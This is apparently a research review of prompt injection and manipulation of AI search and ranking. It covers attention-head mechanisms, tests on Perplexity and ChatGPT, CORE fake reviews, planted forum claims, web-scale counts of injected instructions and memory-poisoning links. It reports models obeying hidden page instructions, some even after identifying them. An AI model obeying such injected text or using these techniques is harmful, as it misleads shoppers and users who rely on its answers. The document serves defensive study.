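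On factual questions, the team traced the signal back to heads in earlier layers. They replaced the name of the wrong answer in the user's argument with a general phrase, such as "a person" for Christopher Columbus, and kept the versions that the model answered correctly. They then selected eight earlier heads in each model and put their outputs from the nameless version into the run with the name. This closed 26 to 63 percent of the gap in correct-answer probability between the two versions. In further tests on whole layers, holding the middle-layer heads' attention fixed removed much of the effect of changes made earlier in the model. The evidence suggests that, on factual questions, early heads take information from the persuasive words and change k, and the middle-layer heads then attend to the favoured answer and copy it.

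The first link is untested for web pages, because the team did not repeat the work on earlier heads with source selection. It may work differently there, because the injected passage referred only to the page that contained it and didn't name a candidate, so the model had to connect the passage with the right letter in some other way. The later steps don't require a name, however. When the team replaced names in the factual arguments with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the arguments persuaded the models less often, but the same middle-layer heads still had the largest effects.

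### The same heads respond to honest evidence

These heads also play a part when legitimate evidence changes a model's answer. In another test, the models read a question they could not answer from the context, and then the same question with the missing evidence added. In every model, the heads the team had found with persuasive arguments ranked among the top three for their effect on this change of answer. Copying the output of Llama's main head from the run with the evidence into the run without it produced the correct answer in 45 percent of 500 cases. For Qwen's two heads, the figures were only 6 and 1 percent.

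*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found attention changes in heads at the same positions in Qwen3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and the closely related Llama-3.1 8B. The models in that study had to pick one word from a numbered list, with no prompt injection. The heads seem to be part of a general mechanism for choosing from a list, which an injection can exploit. An operator couldn't simply switch them off, because the model also relies on them to choose a good source on its merits.

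### A correction and its cost

Sun and colleagues instead trained a small adjustment to how these heads calculate attention, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For source selection, training penalised the model for choosing the injected page and for departing from its original answers on clean prompts. The table gives the results on held-out queries.

| Model | Injected page chosen before | Injected page chosen after | Choices on clean prompts preserved |
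|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 84% | 37% | 75% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 52% | 23% | 82% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 47% | 2% | 68% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 20% | 79% |

The correction reduced selection of the injected page by 29 to 47 points, but it also changed the model's choice of source for 18 to 32 percent of clean prompts. Not every change is a mistake, because the team compared the new choices with the model's earlier ones, not with a correct answer. Changes on this scale would still greatly disrupt a search service, where most queries presumably involve no injection. On factual questions, a similar correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and preserved at least 95 percent of clean decisions.

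OLMo chose the injected page in 2 percent of cases, far below the quarter in which it would probably have chosen that page anyway. The training penalised the page even when it had been the model's first choice without the injection. If Tarnbrook's page were the best source on kettles, this training could make the model leave it out of the answer because of one added passage.

The team also trained and tested the source-selection correction on a single injected passage. Their factual corrections improved accuracy on kinds of argument absent from training, but the team reports no such test with differently worded injections. *Readable Before Actionable* gives a reason for caution, because in its experiments on AI agents, changes to a model's internal state that reduced attacks through one channel, such as a tool's output, transferred poorly to other channels, such as stored memory.

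### From one letter to a written answer

Sun and colleagues studied only controlled choices, in which the model returned a letter, whereas a conversational search engine writes a cited answer. They acknowledge that the same mechanism may not govern free-form answers. Their experiments also measured only which source the model chose, so they don't show whether these heads affect the order in which an answer names the other sources.

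Some evidence from written answers also points to attention. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of detecting injections from the internal activity of two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used 2,000 attacks per model, including orders to reveal hidden instructions, placed in documents that the model had to summarise. One method scored each prompt by how far attention had moved away from the user's task. Prompts with successful attacks scored higher than a random clean prompt 95 percent of the time on Qwen and 89 percent on Gemma, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Prompts with failed attacks did so only 69 and 64 percent of the time.

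This fits the attention account, but it is a correlation, since Gupta and Tembey did not change the attention to see whether the response changed. The measure comes from *Attention Tracker* (2024), which found that only some heads shift towards an injection. The measure also has trouble with long inputs. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested it on older models working as agents, with injections inside long, structured tool outputs, and for most model families it did little better than guessing. The paper had only 51 test cases of this kind, but the same problem could affect search engines, since a context containing many full web pages is also long. The failure doesn't contradict the patching results, because a measure can be too crude to detect an effect that certain heads carry.

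Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, examined written replies by patching whole layers. Their models played a customer-service agent while the user tried to make them abandon the role. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at one layer with its average state from runs in which it had resisted. In the early layers this made almost no difference, but in the most effective later layer it stopped the model from complying in 77 to 92 percent of cases. In Qwen3-4B, that layer was about as deep as the two heads that Sun and colleagues found. Patching only the attention in that layer worked in 21 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for the full state, so most of the signal had arrived from earlier layers.

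When Wen and colleagues placed the instruction in retrieved text instead, patching worked in 43 percent of cases, no more often than a random change of the same size. They suspect that averaging over 300 topics blurred the signal. Patching has therefore not yet located the step at which an injection takes effect in written answers based on web pages.

### Does instruction tuning explain the weakness?

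Pfrommer and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes models sensitive to injected instructions. They credited the idea to Greshake and colleagues and called it only one potential explanation. It would explain how training creates the weakness, while Sun and colleagues describe the calculation through which the weakness operates, so both could be right.

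If they are, instruction tuning probably has its effect before the middle-layer heads. Those heads respond to an order on a web page, an argument from the user and plain evidence alike, so they aren't specific to instructions. Any special sensitivity to instructions would have to lie in the earlier steps that change k, which Sun and colleagues did not trace for source selection. They also used only instruction-tuned models. Running the same pages through each model's untuned version would test the hypothesis more directly.

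*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes a defence, Jatmo, built on the idea that a model never trained to follow instructions will not follow injected ones. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested this idea by training base versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 for a single task. The resulting models were much less vulnerable than an instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo but not immune, which partly supports the idea. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differed in size and developer.

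*Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) compared four open models before and after instruction tuning. Before tuning, all four were most easily misled by false claims presented as the assistant's words. After tuning, three were more easily misled by claims presented as the user's. Tuning seems to increase the influence of text that appears to come from the user. Ye and colleagues found that models can register tool output as a user's words if it is written in that style, so web pages written that way could have the same influence, though neither study tested both steps together.

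Models that follow instructions better are not always easier to hijack. In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) added a second question to search results and checked which question eight models answered. Zephyr-7B scored about as well as Claude 2 on a test of following instructions, but it was the least resistant to the added question, while Claude 2 was one of the two most resistant.

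The difference may lie in what a model does with an instruction after detecting it. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) proposed two causes: models can't distinguish instructions from information, or they haven't learned to ignore embedded instructions. In *Readable Before Actionable*, a classifier reading Qwen-2.5-7B's internal state could usually distinguish a command to carry out from one in a note to summarise if the user had made the difference clear, even when quotation marks were misleading. Changing that part of the state had almost no effect on the model's choice of tool in earlier layers, but in later layers it reversed 82 to 98 percent of choices. A model's internal state can therefore encode that a sentence is only material to summarise without that information yet controlling what the model does.

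## Tests on deployed search services

Researchers can watch an injection take effect inside an open model, but they can't see inside a commercial search service. The service may split, shorten or filter pages before its model reads them, and it adds its own instructions. Researchers can only learn whether an injection still works after these steps by trying it on the service.

### Three ways to test a service

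Suppose researchers want to know whether an injection on the Tarnbrook firm's page would work on a commercial service. They could put an altered copy of the page online, give the service the copy's address and ask for a recommendation. The service would then fetch and read the page itself, but it would not have to find the page by searching.

Researchers could also publish a page containing an injected prompt, wait for search engines to index it, and ask an ordinary question about kettles. The page would then compete with every other kettle page on the web, as it would if a kettle company tried this. But the test could mislead real shoppers, and the competing pages may change while it runs. Researchers can avoid most of the harm by writing about an invented subject that nobody would look up, but then the page has no competitors.

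In a simulation, researchers save a list of search results, alter one of them and ask a language model to rank the list. They can run thousands of trials cheaply without putting anything online. These trials do not test a commercial search product, even one that uses the same model.

Most published tests either give the search service a page's address or simulate the search. Pfrommer and colleagues gave a Perplexity model the addresses of their own pages. Evershed asked ChatGPT to summarise pages with hidden content (*ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*, *The Guardian*, 2024). Greshake and colleagues (2023) similarly opened the altered pages in the browser themselves when they tested Bing Chat.

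Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked commercial search engines in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the researchers had language models query the researchers' own content and did not investigate which sources such systems use. The work therefore belongs with the tests in which the researchers chose the pages.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, describe their four models as having search capabilities, but they simulated the search. Zhang and colleagues' agents sent real queries to Google's index, and the researchers' software simulated edits to certain results by adding text before the agents received them.

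| Test | Who or what chose the pages | What was live | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfrommer and colleagues, Perplexity model | The researchers | Page fetching and the model | Mention order of eight products |
| Pfrommer and colleagues, Perplexity website | The researchers, plus the service's own search | The whole service | Which blender the answer recommended |
| Evershed | The journalist | The whole service | Whether a product summary was favourable |
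| Nestaas and colleagues | The researchers | Search engines and plugin systems | How often a product or plugin was the model's choice |
| Jin and colleagues | Saved Amazon results | The model only | Final place of the last of ten products |
| Zhang and colleagues | A live Google search | The search and the model, but not the edits | Whether a report cited the page or named the item |

None of these tests published an injection on the open web and waited for a service to find it.

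### Perplexity

In 2024, Perplexity offered no programming interface to its full search tool, so Pfrommer and colleagues tested Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that could open web pages. They put altered copies of manufacturers' pages on their own server and asked the model to read and compare them. Each page's address ended in random characters, so it gave no hint about the product. The researchers also wrote their own system instructions, so the test covered Perplexity's page processing and its model but not the instructions Perplexity used when answering customers' questions.

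The team reused the injections from the laboratory attack on GPT-4 Turbo without adapting them to Sonar. The injections still raised the promoted products by 2.89 places on average, or 54 percent of the possible gain, compared with 83 percent on GPT-4 Turbo. The 2.89 and 54 percent figures imply that the average score rose from about 2.7 to 5.6 out of 8, or roughly from sixth place to between third and fourth.

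An attacker who tuned the injections to Sonar might have done better. But the team repeated each injection many times throughout the page, in case the service read only part of it. A shopper visiting such a page would probably notice something odd, and a service could easily catch it by looking for repeated text. We therefore can't infer from the 54 percent what a single sentence on the Tarnbrook page would achieve.

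One of the more successful injections promoted a hand blender, whose average score rose from 1.6 to 5.5. The researchers then tested the same page on Perplexity's public website. In May 2024, the site seemed to use at most three of the web addresses included in a question and to find its other sources through its own search. The researchers therefore supplied only three blender pages. They also changed the order of the pages from one question to the next, because the site appeared to favour pages near the start of the list.

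Without the injection, the answers tended not to recommend any of the three blenders and drew on other sources. With it, they consistently recommended the promoted blender, and two answers included, word for word, a sentence the injection told the model to use.

The copied sentence suggests that the model followed the injected instruction, since praise alone wouldn't normally make it open its answer with a dictated sentence. It also shows that the injection still worked after whatever processing the public site applied. But the evidence is only a few answers about one blender. The team call it anecdotal, and also ephemeral because Perplexity could change its search tool at any time.

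### ChatGPT

Evershed tested ChatGPT's search tool in December 2024, when OpenAI had opened it to paying customers and was encouraging them to make it their default. heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* describes the product part of the test, in which *The Guardian* made a page that looked like a set of camera reviews and asked ChatGPT about the camera. The answers agreed with the invented reviews. When the page also contained a hidden instruction to judge the camera only favourably, ChatGPT did so even though the reviews were negative.

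In this test, the page contained negative reviews of the camera and an instruction to describe it favourably. A model influenced only by the reviews would have criticised the camera, so the favourable answer is hard to explain unless the model followed the instruction. The test distinguishes following an instruction from being persuaded by evidence more clearly than the Perplexity tests do.

The test is much weaker evidence about the order of sources, because ChatGPT was summarising a page that the journalist had chosen and had no rival pages to compare. In an ordinary search, independent reviews of the same camera might have contradicted the page. The published accounts also describe outcomes but give no success rate, so we know that the manipulation was possible but not how reliably it worked.

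dig.watch's *ChatGPT search found vulnerable to manipulation* calls this the first proof of such manipulation on a live AI search tool. That is wrong, since Greshake and colleagues had manipulated Bing Chat in 2023, and the Perplexity tests took place months before *The Guardian*'s. According to dig.watch, OpenAI did not comment on the specific case beyond a general statement about the measures it employs.

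The Perplexity and ChatGPT results are from 2024, and the companies have replaced their models several times since. In Bagga and colleagues' simulation, three newer models ranked listings lower when they contained injected commands, but the models' instructions included a warning about manipulation. It is not known whether commercial search services give their models a similar warning. An injection that worked on ChatGPT in December 2024 might now fail or count against the page, but confirming this would require a new test on the live service.

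### CORE and its stored search results

Jin and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported the highest recent success rate, in a simulation. They tested CORE, which adds text to a product's entry in a list of search results. CORE moved the product to first place in 80.3 percent of trials, averaged over 15 categories and four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

The team tested live models, called through their developers' APIs, on search results it had already collected from Amazon. For each of 200 products in every category, it saved the top ten results, including names, prices, ratings and descriptions. In each trial, a model received a shopper's query and one saved list, with extra text in the tenth product's entry and instructions to rank the products using only the information supplied. The models did not search the web or open any pages, so the 80.3 percent figure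 measures how they rank a list that always contains the altered product.

CORE produces three kinds of text, and the headline figure comes from the most effective one. A short, nearly meaningless string, computed with the help of a small open model, put home and kitchen products first in 31 to 34 percent of trials, depending on the ranking model. A step-by-step argument for the product succeeded in 77 to 84 percent of trials, and the same kind of argument rewritten as a customer review succeeded in 79 to 84 percent.

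The two successful kinds of text use persuasive claims rather than injected instructions. One published example is a fake review of an air fryer, in which an invented customer claims to have tested it for six months and found several named rivals inferior. Twenty volunteers judged samples of each kind and suspected manipulation in 18 percent of the review-style texts and 62 percent of the step-by-step arguments, compared with 12 percent of ordinary product text.

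The attacker in the test also had more information than the Tarnbrook firm would have. A language model was given the shopper's query and all ten products, wrote each text, and then revised it based on how the target model ranked that same list. The firm would not know the exact query or which other kettles would appear with its page. A text tuned to one list may do worse on another, as Kumar and Lakkaraju found when they changed the order of the coffee machines in theirs.

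The starting point is uncertain too. Jin and colleagues report that unedited products never reached the top five, on any model or in any category, and conclude that the models largely follow the order of the search results. But they also say they used the original ranking as the baseline. The promoted product is by definition last in that ranking, so the result may reflect Amazon's order, not what the models did with an unedited list. If the models would have moved some of these products up anyway, the figures overstate the effect of the added text. Chu and Hou's finding that position explained little of the variation in rank makes this plausible.

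In the same tests, Pfrommer and colleagues' method put home and kitchen products first in only 30 to 35 percent of trials. This doesn't show that persuasion works better than an injected instruction, because the two methods didn't have the same access to the models. Jin and colleagues produced the texts for Pfrommer's method with Llama-3.1-8B and then used them on the four commercial models, while CORE's arguments and reviews were produced with feedback from the model under test.

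### Planted claims in pages that a service already uses

A fake review on the Tarnbrook firm's own page has no effect if the search never retrieves that page. Zhang and colleagues studied a way around this, in which someone adds a claim to a discussion thread or other public page that AI agents already retrieve often. Unlike a prompt injection, the claim contains no instructions for the model.

One study tested three open deep-research agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, with GPT-4o mini writing the reports. The text added to a web page recommended something that doesn't exist. It could affect a report only if the search returned that page, so the test included the retrieval step, which most other tests skip.

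The table shows separately how often the search returned an altered page and how often the report then named the invented item. In the first set of tests, the researchers altered one page per topic, and the agents received only short search snippets. In the second set, they altered three pages per topic, and the agents received the full text of Reddit threads.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
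| **Snippets:** search returned an altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report named the item, if the page was returned | 51% | 49% | 38% |
| Report named the item, all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| **Full threads:** search returned an altered page | 36% | 76% | 62% |
| Report named the item, if the page was returned | 53% | 41% | 30% |
| Report named the item, all runs | 19% | 31% | 18% |

In each set, the third row is the product of the first two. For example, for STORM with snippets, 0.76 × 0.49 is about 0.37. Over all runs, the item appeared in 22 to 37 percent of reports.

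The snippet results probably overstate what a real commenter could achieve. The software put the recommendation directly into the snippet, whereas someone who posts on Reddit can't choose which words a search engine will quote. The full-thread results avoid this problem. In those tests, the added text made up at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved, yet the invented item appeared in 18 to 31 percent of all reports. The researchers placed the text at the end of each thread, the least favourable position. They did not test whether moderators would remove such a post or how soon a search engine would index it.

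The attack's success also depended on the subject. In the snippet tests, STORM named an invented roadside assistance company in every report for which the search returned the altered page, but never named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an unfamiliar roadside company fits easily into a discussion of alternatives, while the model is less likely to accept an unknown currency.

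After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already using the forum to try to manipulate AI answers, and changed how they moderate posts. The researchers then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions, adapted from such forums, about substances with little good evidence behind them. The search returned an altered result for 99 questions, and 46 of the reports (10 percent of the total) recommended a nonexistent compound.

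The team asked the commercial deep-research services of Google and OpenAI the same 176 questions used for the open agents and looked at the citations. They did not attack these services, because that would have meant posting false content online. Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated pages 623 times, which was 12 percent of its citations. Nineteen of these were to a single YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract. OpenAI Deep Research cited only three user-generated pages. A planted comment would therefore seem much more likely to influence Google's service, although a report may also draw on pages it does not cite.

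The problem may extend beyond these two services. Mochizuki and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that outsiders could easily modify 7 to 30 percent of the sources that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited.

A well-known accident shows that a false claim can pass through every stage of a live service. Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after its search returned an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Nobody had to give the service the page's address or alter its search results. The joke's author was presumably not trying to influence an AI system, so we can't infer from this case how often a deliberate attempt would succeed.

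Planted claims and injected instructions also tend to affect different parts of an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' published example, the report still recommends several real restaurants before the invented one. The researchers recorded whether a name appeared but not how early. An injection that tells the model to put one product first targets the order of mention directly. A planted recommendation might be enough to get the Tarnbrook kettle into an answer, but these tests provide no evidence that it would come first.

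### When every seller manipulates

Most of these tests altered one product and left its competitors unchanged. Nestaas and colleagues also tested what happens when several sellers attack the same search engine. In tests that included Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, they found that one seller's injection gave its competitors a reason to inject prompts too. As more sellers did so, all the products became less visible in the search results.

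This is another prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the Tarnbrook and a rival kettle each appear in 60 of 100 answers while both firms are honest. The following numbers are invented, with the Tarnbrook's result first in each pair:

| | Rival stays honest | Rival injects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tarnbrook stays honest** | 60, 60 | 30, 90 |
| **Tarnbrook injects** | 90, 30 | 40, 40 |

Injecting raises the Tarnbrook from 60 answers to 90 if the rival doesn't inject, and from 30 to 40 if it does. Each firm therefore gains by injecting whatever the other does, but if both inject, each gets 40 answers instead of the 60 it would get if neither did.

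A change in mention order alone could not produce losses for everyone, so the answers must be leaving some products out or covering them in less detail. This is worse for sellers than what Puerto and colleagues found with honest edits, where the gains shrank to almost nothing as more pages used the same technique. Shoppers lose as well, because the answers contain less information about the products they asked to compare.

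Nestaas and colleagues also explored attacks that start from a page other than the one they target. A seller may therefore be affected even if it injects no prompts into its own pages. If it checks only those pages, it could miss text on another site that affects how a model treats its product.

The same incentive to manipulate a model exists wherever it chooses between competing suppliers. Nestaas and colleagues tested this with plugins, which are outside tools a model can call on, and made one plugin up to 7.2 times more likely to be selected than a comparable competitor. Because this figure is for the choice of a tool, it can't be used to estimate effects on the order of sources in an answer.

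Jin and colleagues ran a smaller contest by adding a different one of CORE's three kinds of text to each of the top three products in a list. The result depended heavily on the products' order in the input. GPT-4o ranked the product with the fake review first about 74 percent of the time when it was listed first. When it was listed third, GPT-4o ranked it first 58 percent of the time if the product with the gibberish string was at the top of the list, but only 27 percent if the product with the step-by-step argument was. When all the sellers manipulate their text, a good position in the underlying search can again decide which of them benefits.

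The dilemma also depends on the attack being profitable. If a service ranked pages containing injected instructions lower, as GPT-5 did in Bagga and colleagues' simulation, the Tarnbrook might fall from 60 answers to 20 by injecting while its rival did not, so it would have no reason to start. But a convincing fake review might still be profitable, so sellers could switch from injected instructions to false claims and continue the contest.

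## Injected instructions found on the public web

If sellers gain by injecting prompts, some have probably started, and archived copies of the web should contain their injections. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About one in ten was meant to improve someone's reputation. Most of the others were meant to disrupt AI systems, protect content or detect bots. In tests, models seldom followed any of the injections.

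### How the researchers found and checked them

The main source was the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl. The team processed about half of it, covering 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for servers and can find some that no web page links to.

To search this much text, the researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. They took phrases from research papers, industry reports and known attacks, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to catch variations. The search found 31,206 matches.

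Many matches were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers looked at the text around the matches, judging near-identical ones as a group and opening some of the pages in a browser. They kept a match only if it was meant to instruct an AI system, not to quote or explain such an instruction. They accepted all matches in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there. They confirmed 43 percent of the Common Crawl matches and nearly all of those from Censys and Shodan.

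Only the Common Crawl results can show how often injections occur, because the team found the other injections by searching for the phrases. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages contained an injection, or about 8 per million. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives a rate of roughly 13 per million. That figure appears to come from dividing the injections from all three sources by the number of Common Crawl pages, which would make it too high.

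### Why pages and hosts give different pictures

The table shows what the injections seemed intended to do. Many had more than one aim, so the rows overlap.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
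| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive injections as offensive, but many may be self-defence. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts had both disruptive and protective injections, because the counts for the two groups add up to 1,617 more than the total. The most common template instructs the model to return random numbers, and one published example combines this with a warning against using the site's content to train AI. Injections that detect bots typically instruct any AI reading the page to include a certain phrase in its reply, which can expose an automated job application, for example.

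The injections aimed at reputation matter most for search:

| Type of reputation injection | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote content or a product | 1,040 | 1,006 | 35 |
| Demand citation | 542 | 541 | 2 |
| Demand a positive review | 502 | 431 | 85 |
| Add links to a site | 346 | 184 | 10 |
| Promote a job candidate | 48 | 40 | 23 |

Promotion was the most common type of instruction when counted by page, but the demand for a positive review was the most common when counted by host. If the Tarnbrook firm added the same instruction to the template for all 540 pages of its website, counting pages would give 540 cases, although the firm had made only one decision. If 540 sellers on a marketplace each added an instruction to their own listing, counting hosts would give only one case.

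Site operators wrote 81 percent of the injections in Common Crawl. Another 18 percent came from people who supplied content, such as job advertisements, to someone else's platform, and 2 percent came from comments and other user interactions.

Nearly all of the 542 injections that demand citation follow the template mentioned earlier, in which a page calls itself authoritative. The template appears on 540 pages of a single host, and the identical wording suggests that one operator added it to the whole site. These injections show that someone has tried to force citations this way, but not that the practice is widespread.

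Counting hosts can also mislead. Another template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, almost always once per host. One unusual HTTP header appears on nearly the same number of hosts, 1,017. Most likely, many servers share a configuration, in which case a single person or piece of software could be responsible for half the hosts in the study.

### Which injections could reach a search engine's model

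About half of the injections were in HTTP headers. A system that gives its model only the text of a page would discard them, so they could not affect its answers. Another 1,716 were in JSON data, mostly the kind that website owners add to describe a page to search engines. A search service may read this data even though visitors never see it.

At most about one in a million of the pages searched contained a reputation injection. If a conversational search engine picked ten pages at random for each answer, it would encounter an injection in at most about one of every 100,000 answers. Real searches aren't random, and presumably favor popular sites. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites overall, but more common on some kinds of site, including shopping sites, even among popular ones. The rate for a shopping question could therefore be much higher or lower than this average.

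Injections are far more common in résumés, which AI systems may use to rank applicants. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), cited by Nakibly and Babo, found hidden injections in about 1 percent of real résumés. That is more than a thousand times the rate for web pages, although the studies used different methods. Job applicants have an obvious reason to influence a ranking, while most web pages aren't selling anything. A similar count of the product pages that search engines retrieve for shoppers would be more useful here than a rate for the whole web.

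Many injections had been online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already had an injection then. Others disappeared quickly. By January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone, in some cases because a job advertisement had expired.

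### Whether models obeyed them

To test whether these injections work, the team took 100 with different wording, each with the page it came from. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, 5,200 runs in all, and read every response to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
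| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of the page's markup, without which an instruction in white letters on a white background looks like any other sentence.

The low rates for HTML source and full server responses partly reflect failed runs. These inputs are much longer than plain text and often exceeded the amount of text a model could accept. Runs that produced no usable summary counted as not following the injection. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate to about 1.4 percent for HTML and 0.3 percent for full responses, so the failures explain only a small part of the difference from plain text.

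Some formats may also have left the injection out, since headers appear only in the full server response and a snapshot of the displayed page may omit hidden elements. Runs in which the model never received the instruction would still have counted as resistance. The extra length of the HTML could also have weakened the instruction's effect, as Yin and colleagues suggested for long passages. The missing clues are a plausible explanation, but the test did not separate their effect from the effects of these other differences.

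Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the injections most often, in 8 percent of plain-text runs and 4.2 percent of all runs. Across all formats, medium-sized models followed them in 0.6 percent of runs and large models in 1.2 percent. The two closed-weight models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed them in five of 800 runs, or 0.6 percent. The rates reported for plain text imply that all five runs were in that format, so the closed models followed about 2.5 percent of the injections there. That rate is more relevant to a search service that reduces pages to plain text.

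The closed models pointed out the injection in 25 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for the small models. In six runs across all the models, a model identified the injection but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

These rates are far below the near-total success of some injections in the reranking tests. Qian and colleagues wrote those injections to change a ranking, whereas website owners can't know what task a visiting model will have. Many of the web injections are also instructions to do something conspicuous, such as return random numbers instead of a summary.

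The test can't show how often a web injection would change the order of sources, because the model read only one page at a time. The model might refuse to print random numbers but still accept a page's claim to be the best source on kettles. The 100 injections also covered every aim in the study, so the results are weak evidence about the minority that promote a product or instruct the model to cite a page.

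### Injections that a search for phrases would miss

Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound. Their method could miss instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording. It would also miss a site that shows an injection only to certain AI systems and sends a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

The choice of search phrases also affects what the injections appear to have in common. The team found that 99 percent of the injections told the model to abandon its task, and concluded that direct commands are far more common than subtle persuasion. But many of the search phrases were themselves commands of this kind. A polite sentence recommending the Tarnbrook to AI shopping assistants would probably not have matched any of them.

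Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, reported an example of this less obvious kind in March 2026. *Fooling AI Agents*, by its research group Unit 42, describes a scam site impersonating a well-known betting platform. Visible text in the page's footer presented the site as the official one and the only source to trust. In another example, hidden text on the website of a spa in Costa Rica requested a positive review describing the spa's advantages over its competitors.

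Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8 percent, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found that 87 percent of the injections in their sample were invisible to visitors. The two samples are very different, because Unit 42 drew on the company's own security monitoring rather than a broad copy of the web. Promotion in search was not among the three most common aims of the injections Unit 42 found, which were irrelevant output, data destruction and getting past AI content moderation. Unit 42 published percentages but no totals, so its figures can't show how common any of these practices are.

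Google published a study of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches and had people check the results. Some websites contained instructions meant to make AI assistants promote the site's business over others, including an elaborate one that seemed to come from automated search-optimization software.

Google also reported a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. This category covers attempts to steal data or damage a user's computer. Google counted search optimization separately, so the figure does not measure growth in search manipulation. Because Google gave no totals, the rise could be a few dozen extra injections or several thousand.

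### A newer count from GitHub

In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published a count of injected instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and AI agents now sort bug reports and review proposed changes. They looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent would receive, rather than for particular phrases. They used models to classify this text and checked the results by hand.

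Researchers found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI among 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments, or 16 per million. Only 43 were attacks. Two thirds of the 2,281 were messages that projects had left for their own agents, and most of the rest either restricted what agents could do or set the language and style of AI-written reviews.

They also tried a list of phrases similar to the one used for the web. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of these were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection. Checking by hand removes false alarms, as it did in the web study, but can't recover injections that the phrases didn't match.

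The rate of hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new bug reports and proposed changes between June and September 2026. Most of the increase came from projects coordinating their own agents, so more text written for AI systems does not necessarily mean more attempts to manipulate them. The same may be true of web pages.

Nakibly and Babo then tested the 43 attacks on five newer models in simulations of the jobs the attackers had targeted. Four of the models, including three versions of Claude, never followed an injected instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight. It did not take the same actions when the researchers removed the hidden comments, so the injections had caused them.

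GPT-5.6 Luna followed the injected instructions in four of the eight attacks meant to change its verdict on a bug report, but in only four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. The samples are small, but the results fit the earlier suggestion that a request to put one kettle first could succeed more often than a request for passwords.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) described a different way to promote a company, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Many AI assistants can store information about a user and use it in later conversations. If a company gets an assistant to remember it as a trusted source, that memory could influence answers long after the user leaves the company's website.

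The method starts with a link, often behind a button for summarising a page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests the summary but also instructs the assistant to remember a company as a source to trust, cite or recommend.

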